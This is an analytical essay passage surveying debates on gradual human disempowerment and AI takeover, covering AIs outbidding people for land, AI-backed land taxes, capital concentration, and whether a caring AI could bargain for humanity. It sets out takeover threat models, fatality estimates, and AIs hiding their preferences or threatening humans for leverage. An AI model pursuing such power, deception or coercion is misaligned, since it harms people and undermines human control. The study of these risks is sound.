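Unlike mice, humans can read the laws and complain about them, and for a while they would also run the police and the power stations. The story is a better guide to what would happen after humans lost these advantages than to how quickly they would lose them.

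### Outbid for land and energy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could struggle to meet basic needs in an economy richer than any before it. AIs need land, energy and raw materials, and may get more value out of them than people do. If so, they will outbid people for them. Entertainment might cost almost nothing while food and heating became unaffordable.

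Suppose a woman has a fund worth 100 years of upkeep, meaning the land and energy she needs to live. It grows at 5 percent a year, and for now she pays her bills from other income. If the price of upkeep grows at 3 percent, the fund will be worth about 484 years of upkeep after 82 years. If the price grows at 8 percent, the fund's value in years of upkeep after *t* years is

100 × (1.05 ÷ 1.08)^*t*,

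which falls to 10 after 82 years.

If she has to pay for her upkeep out of the fund, it falls to 10 after only 39 years and runs out about eight years later. She would have little warning, because the fund at first earns almost five times what she spends, and its dollar value keeps rising for about thirty years.

The price of land could easily rise that fast, because nobody can make much more of it. If landowners receive a constant share of all income, rents grow as fast as the economy, and anyone whose wealth grows more slowly falls behind. Trammell and Patel (2025) put the share of income that now goes to natural resources at about 5 percent in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They think this share may stay low for a long time, but would presumably reach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Rents would grow faster than the economy while that share was rising.

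However, people who already own enough land and a source of energy have nothing to fear from high prices, and can refuse every offer. Humans start out owning nearly all the land, so the immediate danger is to renters. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others could protect themselves cheaply, since the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They would then have to keep the land for good, and whether they could would depend on what it costs to hold.

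### Taxes that apply to everyone

In an online discussion, one commenter suggested that AIs could vote to raise taxes on land until humans died out. This would be lawful, and the tax could apply equally to every landowner.

A family might earn $50,000 a year from a farm that an AI would pay $500,000 a year to cover with solar panels. If the government taxes land at 80 percent of the rent it could fetch, the family owes $400,000 a year and can't afford to stay. They can rent the farm to the AI and keep $100,000 a year, but they then have to pay for housing and food while AIs bid for the other farms too. If the tax is 100 percent, they keep none of the rent.

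Economists have long liked land taxes because owners can't move land abroad or produce less of it when the tax goes up. That makes a land tax harder to block than outright robbery. An AI might defend human property for fear of being robbed next, but an AI that expected to use its own land profitably would have little to fear from a land tax. The AIs with the most reason to object would be those that expected to live on their savings one day.

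Another commenter doubted that AIs would try this, since others could later do the same to them, and pointed out that people leave groups like the Amish alone. The Amish have kept their way of life among much richer neighbours, but they also pay property tax, which they can afford because their farms and workshops make money. In colonial Kenya, British officials taxed African households in cash partly to make people leave their own fields and work for settlers.

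AIs could raise taxes only if they could vote or sway voters. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses AI-run corporations, answers fears of disempowerment by noting that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests paying people who lose their jobs to automation. This is a good answer as long as voters can tell what a tax law will do to them, but it would be weaker if they relied on AIs to draft and explain the law.

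### Losing to rivals that spend nothing on people

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep humans in charge to lose business to firms that let AIs make decisions, because AIs decide faster. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. An AI that cared a little about people might still neglect them if its rivals put every spare dollar into growth.

How much this matters depends on the cost of looking after people. Suppose two countries start out equal, and each would grow by 30 percent a year if it invested as much as it could. One of them diverts 1 percent of that investment to its people and grows by 29.7 percent. After a century it is still 79 percent as large as its rival. If it diverts 20 percent instead, it grows by 24 percent a year and is less than a tenth as large as its rival after 49 years.

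In a debate about the paper, one sceptic estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 percent of world output, and expected that share to shrink as the economy grew. Another participant replied that food is too low a standard, and that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take roughly all of today's output. Both can be right. The burden would be heavy early on and trivial in an economy a thousand times larger, so the risky period is before the economy has grown that much. Even a small burden could be fatal if the rivals were so evenly matched that a slight lead would win a war.

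Trammell and Patel describe a related problem with taxing capital, meaning machines, buildings and everything else productive except labour. Investors can put their new money wherever taxes are lowest. If a low-tax country and a high-tax country start level, the low-tax one will have twice as much capital after roughly a decade with returns of 5 percent a year, and in less than a year with returns of 100 percent. Other countries can punish a tax haven today because it is small, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow them all.

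### Harm as a by-product

Rival AIs could damage the climate the way rival whaling fleets depleted Antarctic whales. An AI that builds a factory gets all the output, but the heat affects everyone on Earth.

The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, roughly as the robot economy does in *AI 2027*, it would reach 1 percent of that sunlight in six years. The waste heat would then warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar panels on the ground would cause much less warming, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

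People could sue for damages, but courts often base those partly on lost earnings, and people without jobs would have no earnings to lose. The AIs might agree to limit the heat for their own sake, but they would choose a limit that suited their machines, and it might be too hot for wheat.

War between AIs could also cut off food and power to people whom neither side meant to hurt. The sceptic who thought that feeding people would take few resources still found it quite plausible that conflict during the arrival of powerful AI would kill more than half of them.

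### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* also explains why people are mostly spared such things today. Voters and shoppers deliberately steer governments and firms, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't function without people. For over a century about 60 percent of American national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending is now about 70 percent of the economy. Firms serve people because people have money, and they have it mainly because firms need workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

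Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them. But if AIs kept spreading such an ideology, it could survive the people it harmed.

If AIs replaced people in all these roles, the safeguards would weaken together, even if nobody planned it. People might still live well for a long time. The paper compares them to Indigenous artists in North America, who have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors but live in states that other people dominate.

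The usual remedy for lost wages is for governments to tax AI and pay everyone an income. But people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. A precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil money and so has less need to listen to taxpayers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent oil money on jobs, subsidies and hospitals while allowing their citizens little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass AI taxes early, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. However, even oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

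The fullest reply, an essay called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that the income will go to the machines' owners, who are human. If AIs earn wages too, competition from unlimited copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would also have strong reasons to stay in charge, and would have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. The essay therefore expects power to end up with a small group of humans. It guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than such a concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

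Kulveit answered that holding an office is different from having power. Britain's tax collectors work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but His Majesty has almost no say in what they collect. Another commenter objected that British kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, James II fled, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered what had happened to those two. So the example fits a takeover by threat at least as well as it fits a gradual loss of power.

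The essay's reassurance also depends heavily on the AIs being aligned, so it offers much less comfort if rival AIs are misaligned. Its best attempt to defend the paper is a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. The AIs don't seek power, but they spend over 99 percent of the value they create on their own aims and pass on the rest. People who refuse to use them fall behind those who accept. Rivalry traps people here, since a single government could at least decide to wait for better AIs.

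Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out resistance. In that scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society moves toward disaster with little opposition. Jedlička expects major conflict, which may begin before powerful AI arrives, merely because people think it is coming. Starting early would help people resist, because strikes and elections work best while employers and governments still need them.

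### Who would own the machines?

In their December 2025 essay, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate unless wars or taxes break it up. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to swing them, so when the rich saved more, returns on capital fell and wages rose. Robots that can swing their own hammers would end this correction. Restrepo (2025) similarly finds that labour's share of income shrinks toward zero in a model where computers can do all economically valuable work.

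Those who started rich, saved most and invested best would then come to own nearly everything. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public stock held by households, while the poorer half own 1 percent. Many of the fastest-growing companies are also private and closed to small investors. So even if humans kept all the world's capital, most individuals might have very little. Trammell and Patel would tax capital steeply and progressively, preferably in every country at once. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the prediction that labour's share will fall to zero and the claim that a global tax is essentially the only remedy.

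Other critics thought the essay focused on the wrong owners. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the essay's assumptions, including that humans survive, control their investments and remain the main owners. If AIs may own property, the patient savers who end up with most of the wealth will probably be AIs. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows at 8 percent a year while human wealth grows at 5 percent. They will own half of the total after about 163 years without breaking any law. This is a difficulty for Assadi's plan to protect human property, which begins by letting AIs own property.

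*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares humans to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and ran the government. Within two centuries the aristocrats were minor figures, even in countries that had no political revolution. The new wealth was in factories and railways, which often started small and needed little of the aristocrats' money. It would also have been hard for them to buy a share of everything, as it is for investors now, because the companies that will matter most are often too new or too private to invest in.

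Commenters pointed out that many British aristocrats' heirs are still very rich, though others noted that most of Europe's nobility fared worse. The British comparison suggests that humans would lose influence more than they would become poor. But it may not hold for AIs, because industrialization made food cheaper in Britain and factory owners did not need the aristocrats' food to run their machines. Another commenter argued that well-aligned AIs would change the outcome, as if the aristocrats had employed loyal industrialists, but this helps only if people can get such AIs.

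*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) objects to using standard economic models at all. These models assume that property is secure, but ownership is often just a database record that somebody has to enforce. They also assume that production ultimately serves human consumers, but AIs with their own goals would be consumers too. Comparative advantage is also less reassuring than usual, because it depends on workers being unable to do two jobs at once, and an AI can start another copy of itself.

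Trammell and Patel suggest that people no longer needed for production could still demand a say if enough of them could do serious damage, for instance with engineered viruses. A commenter on their essay pointed out that viruses threaten people more than governments run by machines. If the threat worked, such a government would have a good reason to want fewer people.

### A tiny share of a vast economy

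Many optimists accept that humans' share of the economy will shrink but don't think this matters. If the economy grew 10,000-fold and humans received only 0.1 percent of its income, they would still earn ten times what the whole world earns today. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone in luxury, provided humans could still collect it. *On Owning Galaxies* makes fun of people who worry about an underclass that owns only continents or planets.

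The reply is right about anything that AIs can make more of. In the example of the woman with the fund, 8 percent inflation in land and energy prices cut the amount of each she could buy by nine-tenths. If the prices of manufactured goods stayed flat, the fund would buy about 55 times as many of them as it did at the start.

Land is different because a small share of income buys only a small share of it. Suppose humans spent their entire 0.1 percent on renting average land. If payments for natural resources made up 5 percent of all income, humans could rent 2 percent of the world's land, or about 370 square metres for each of eight billion people. If those payments made up all income, each person could rent about 19 square metres, roughly the size of a small bedroom and a bathroom. Farmers now use about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person.

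People could live on much less land than they do now. They could build upwards, move to deserts and make food in factories. AIs might also lose interest in the Earth once they could build in space. Cheap energy would solve most of the problem, but for some decades AIs might be rich enough to outbid people for energy and not yet able to get much of it elsewhere.

People might therefore be safer with a guaranteed amount of land and energy than with money or shares. A law could reserve a plot and a power supply for each person, untaxed and impossible to sell, so that rising prices could not force anyone to give them up. Voters could pass that law today at little cost. But for it to keep protecting people, AIs that don't care about them would have to leave it in place even as the surrounding land became more valuable every year.

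## Whether one rival that cares about humans would be enough

A law reserving land for people would be safer if at least one powerful AI wanted people to keep it. Animals sometimes have such a protector. Douglas and Kristine Tompkins, who made their money in clothing, bought huge tracts of Chile and Argentina for wildlife, and about a million acres of it became Chilean national parks in 2018. Most Chileans didn't have to care about the animals for this to work, as long as the Tompkinses did and Chile respected their ownership.

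If human values are what protect animals, the values of a single AI might protect people. With several powerful AIs, at least one is more likely to care about humans, and it could bargain with the others for human survival.

### The chance that at least one cares

Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a 5 percent chance of caring about humans. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one cares is

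1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent.

If each of ten AIs has a 5 percent chance of caring about humans, and they turn out independently, the chance that at least one cares is about 40 percent. If all ten share the same flaws, it stays near 5 percent. The truth is probably somewhere in between. For example, if there is an 80 percent chance that they share the same flaws and a 20 percent chance that they turn out independently, the chance that at least one cares is about 12 percent.

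Adding AIs also makes it more likely that one will be hostile. Suppose each AI has a 5 percent chance of caring about humans, a 5 percent chance of wanting them dead, and a 90 percent chance of indifference. With ten independent AIs, the chance of having at least one that cares and none that are hostile is 25 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single AI. That chance peaks at about 26 percent with thirteen AIs and falls to 7 percent with fifty, because at least one of the fifty is very likely to be hostile.

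An AI could be dangerous without hating people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from mass deaths, for instance in a pandemic. An AI protecting humans would have to stop every attempt to cause them, because a single successful attempt might be enough to kill a large number of people.

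Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object to the 5 percent figure. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, they accept that if people could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal for humanity. But they think developers are nowhere near able to do that. If each AI had a one in a million chance of caring about people in the right way, the chance that at least one of ten AIs would do so is only about one in a hundred thousand.

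### How alike today's models are

Recent studies suggest that models from different developers are far from independent. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit into multiple-choice dilemmas in which each option reflected a different value, such as security or kindness. They gave these to five American and five Chinese models and recorded how often each model chose each value. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, where 1 means a perfect match. Between any two of the 47 human participants, it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

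The people looked more varied than the models partly by chance, because each person answered only about 110 questions while most of the models answered thousands. The models' average choices also closely matched the average human's, so the similarity among models could be good news if developers everywhere are giving their models ordinary human priorities. However, the models' answers to a questionnaire about their values had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values they chose in the dilemmas, so a model whose answers express care for people may not act that way.

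*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) compared the values of 106 models with those of about 95,000 respondents to a worldwide survey. The large proprietary models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range, while smaller open models were more scattered. If this pattern continues, the AI with unusual values may well be one of the weaker ones, with little to offer the others in a bargain.

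Leading models agreed with one another on 91 percent of moral verdicts in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026). They usually agreed with people too, but gave different kinds of reasons than people do, so they might disagree with people in unfamiliar situations.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so AIs could become more alike as they improve.

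Even so, one AI that cares about humans may be enough to protect them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. But 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, while the best single model got 90.5 percent right and a majority vote got 84.3 percent. Someone using these models could not tell which one to believe, but a caring AI could act without waiting for people to identify it. Knowing the law is very different from caring about people, though, and none of these studies can show how alike the goals of superintelligences would be.

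### What it would cost to spare humans

An AI that cares about humans is more likely to succeed in bargaining for their safety if the other AIs would lose little by leaving humans alone. Soares started a long argument about how much they would lose with his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that an AI with no interest in people would kill them as it used up the energy in living things and built collectors around the Sun, and also to stop them from building another superintelligence.

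Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied that Soares should have estimated how much the AI would gain. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more on protecting the environment or respecting other people's gods. He concluded that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more to the AI than the resources it could gain.

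Soares answered that the post was only about AIs that did not care at all, and that making an AI care even slightly was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In another discussion, Christiano argued that humans are the only advanced minds we know, and that they do care a little about weaker creatures. Soares doubted that humans would just give such creatures what they wanted, since people would also be tempted to improve them. But the exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep people and alter them instead of killing them.

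Greenblatt later gave a rough estimate that, if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about an 85 percent chance that they had at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After accounting for other dangers, such as killing during the takeover, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at around 25 percent.

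The motive in these estimates could be trade instead of kindness. Greenblatt thought more than half of it might come from trade with others who cared about humans, such as aliens the AI might one day meet. A rival on Earth that cared about humans could also trade for their survival, and much sooner.

In a discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter objected that someone who cares slightly about something may still spend nothing on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy, and an AI might prefer the galaxy to humanity. Greenblatt replied that some kinds of concern don't shrink as the alternatives get better. Few people would kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy, including people who usually try to do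 the most good overall.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers people who think that superintelligences will spare the Earth simply because the solar system is so big. He argues that sparing it would still mean giving up some sunlight, even if only a little. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but Arnault will not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so, since all our bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts. He and Christiano therefore disagree mostly about whether an AI would want to keep people alive.

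### How rivalry changes the price

If there are several AIs, the one collecting the sunlight might leave some for humans without caring about them, because another AI could offer it something it values more in exchange. Similarly, Arnault might well give a stranger $77 if the stranger's friend gave him $100.

An AI that cares about humans might pay its rivals to spare them, but the rivals could demand far more than they would lose by sparing humans. If the caring AI were willing to give up half of its wealth to save humanity, its rivals could demand nearly half, so it would have good reason to hide how much it cared. Some rivals might even threaten people to extract a payment. Greenblatt mentions threats as a possible but unlikely reason for an AI to harm humans.

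Sparing humans would also put an AI at a disadvantage unless its rivals slowed down too. If each AI's industry doubles every year, and one pauses for a month to move people somewhere safe while its rivals keep building, it will fall about 6 percent behind, which could be enough to lose a war. Christiano thought that conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that got ahead by a few days could win a much larger share of everything. Adding rivals makes it more likely that some AI cares about humans, but it can also greatly increase how much that AI loses by sparing them. A jointly built AI could solve this problem by making all of them pause, if they agreed to build it before the damage was done.

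The other AIs might also overrule the caring one. In the earlier coalition example with three AIs, any one AI could protect humans by refusing to help throw them out. But with four AIs of similar strength, the other three could throw out both the caring AI and the humans.

### Pets, zoos and sheep

An AI could care about something close to humans without caring about what humans want. *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026), a lecture, describes two happy dogs that have good food, exercise and healthcare and do no work, though their distant ancestors were wolves. People also love pugs, but have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

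Zoos often care more about a species than about any one animal. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because his genes were already common in the European breeding programme. Other zoos had offered to take him, and a private buyer reportedly offered 500,000 euros. The zoo turned them all down, so a rival's willingness to pay is not always enough to save the animal.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight concern it had for people. If conservationists could remove parasites that eat animals alive, they might do so, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly edit people to suit its tastes. It might grant every human wish, including somebody's wish for everyone to die. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms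 that are the most numerous animals.

Christiano thought this made kindness sound stranger than it is. If ordinary people found that the creatures they were helping hated the help, they would try something else. Humans could tell an AI what they disliked, which a pug cannot do. That would help if the AI cared about people's wishes, but not if it cared only about the survival of the species or the beauty of the Earth. The Tompkinses bought a large ranch in Patagonia and sold nearly all its sheep and cattle so that the grassland could recover for wild animals, and an AI that loved nature might remove most humans for the same reason.

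### Living under a patron

Even an AI that cared about people in the right way would leave them dependent on it. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow compares people in this position to pets, which are still pets even if their owners are kind. He draws on Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, even if he never does. Citizens can challenge a government and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People couldn't challenge or overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow thinks they would be unfree however well it treated them.

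By this standard, a patron might keep people alive and comfortable but could not give them a secure share in decisions. Several caring AIs might help a little, since people could appeal to one against another. With only one, people would have no other caring AI to turn to, and its rivals could end the arrangement by defeating it.

This kind of protection depends on an AI's values, unlike the protection in Assadi's property argument. Rivalry helps mainly when a different AI would otherwise have ruled alone, because it can keep that AI from overruling the one that cares about humans.

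It therefore seems better to make each AI more likely to care about humans than to build more AIs. With ten independent AIs, doubling each one's chance of caring from 5 to 10 percent raises the chance that at least one cares from 40 to 65 percent. Building twenty AIs instead of ten raises it to 64 percent, but also doubles the number of AIs that could turn out hostile. If the AIs all turn out alike, better training still doubles the chance that at least one cares, from 5 to 10 percent, while building ten more doesn't change it.
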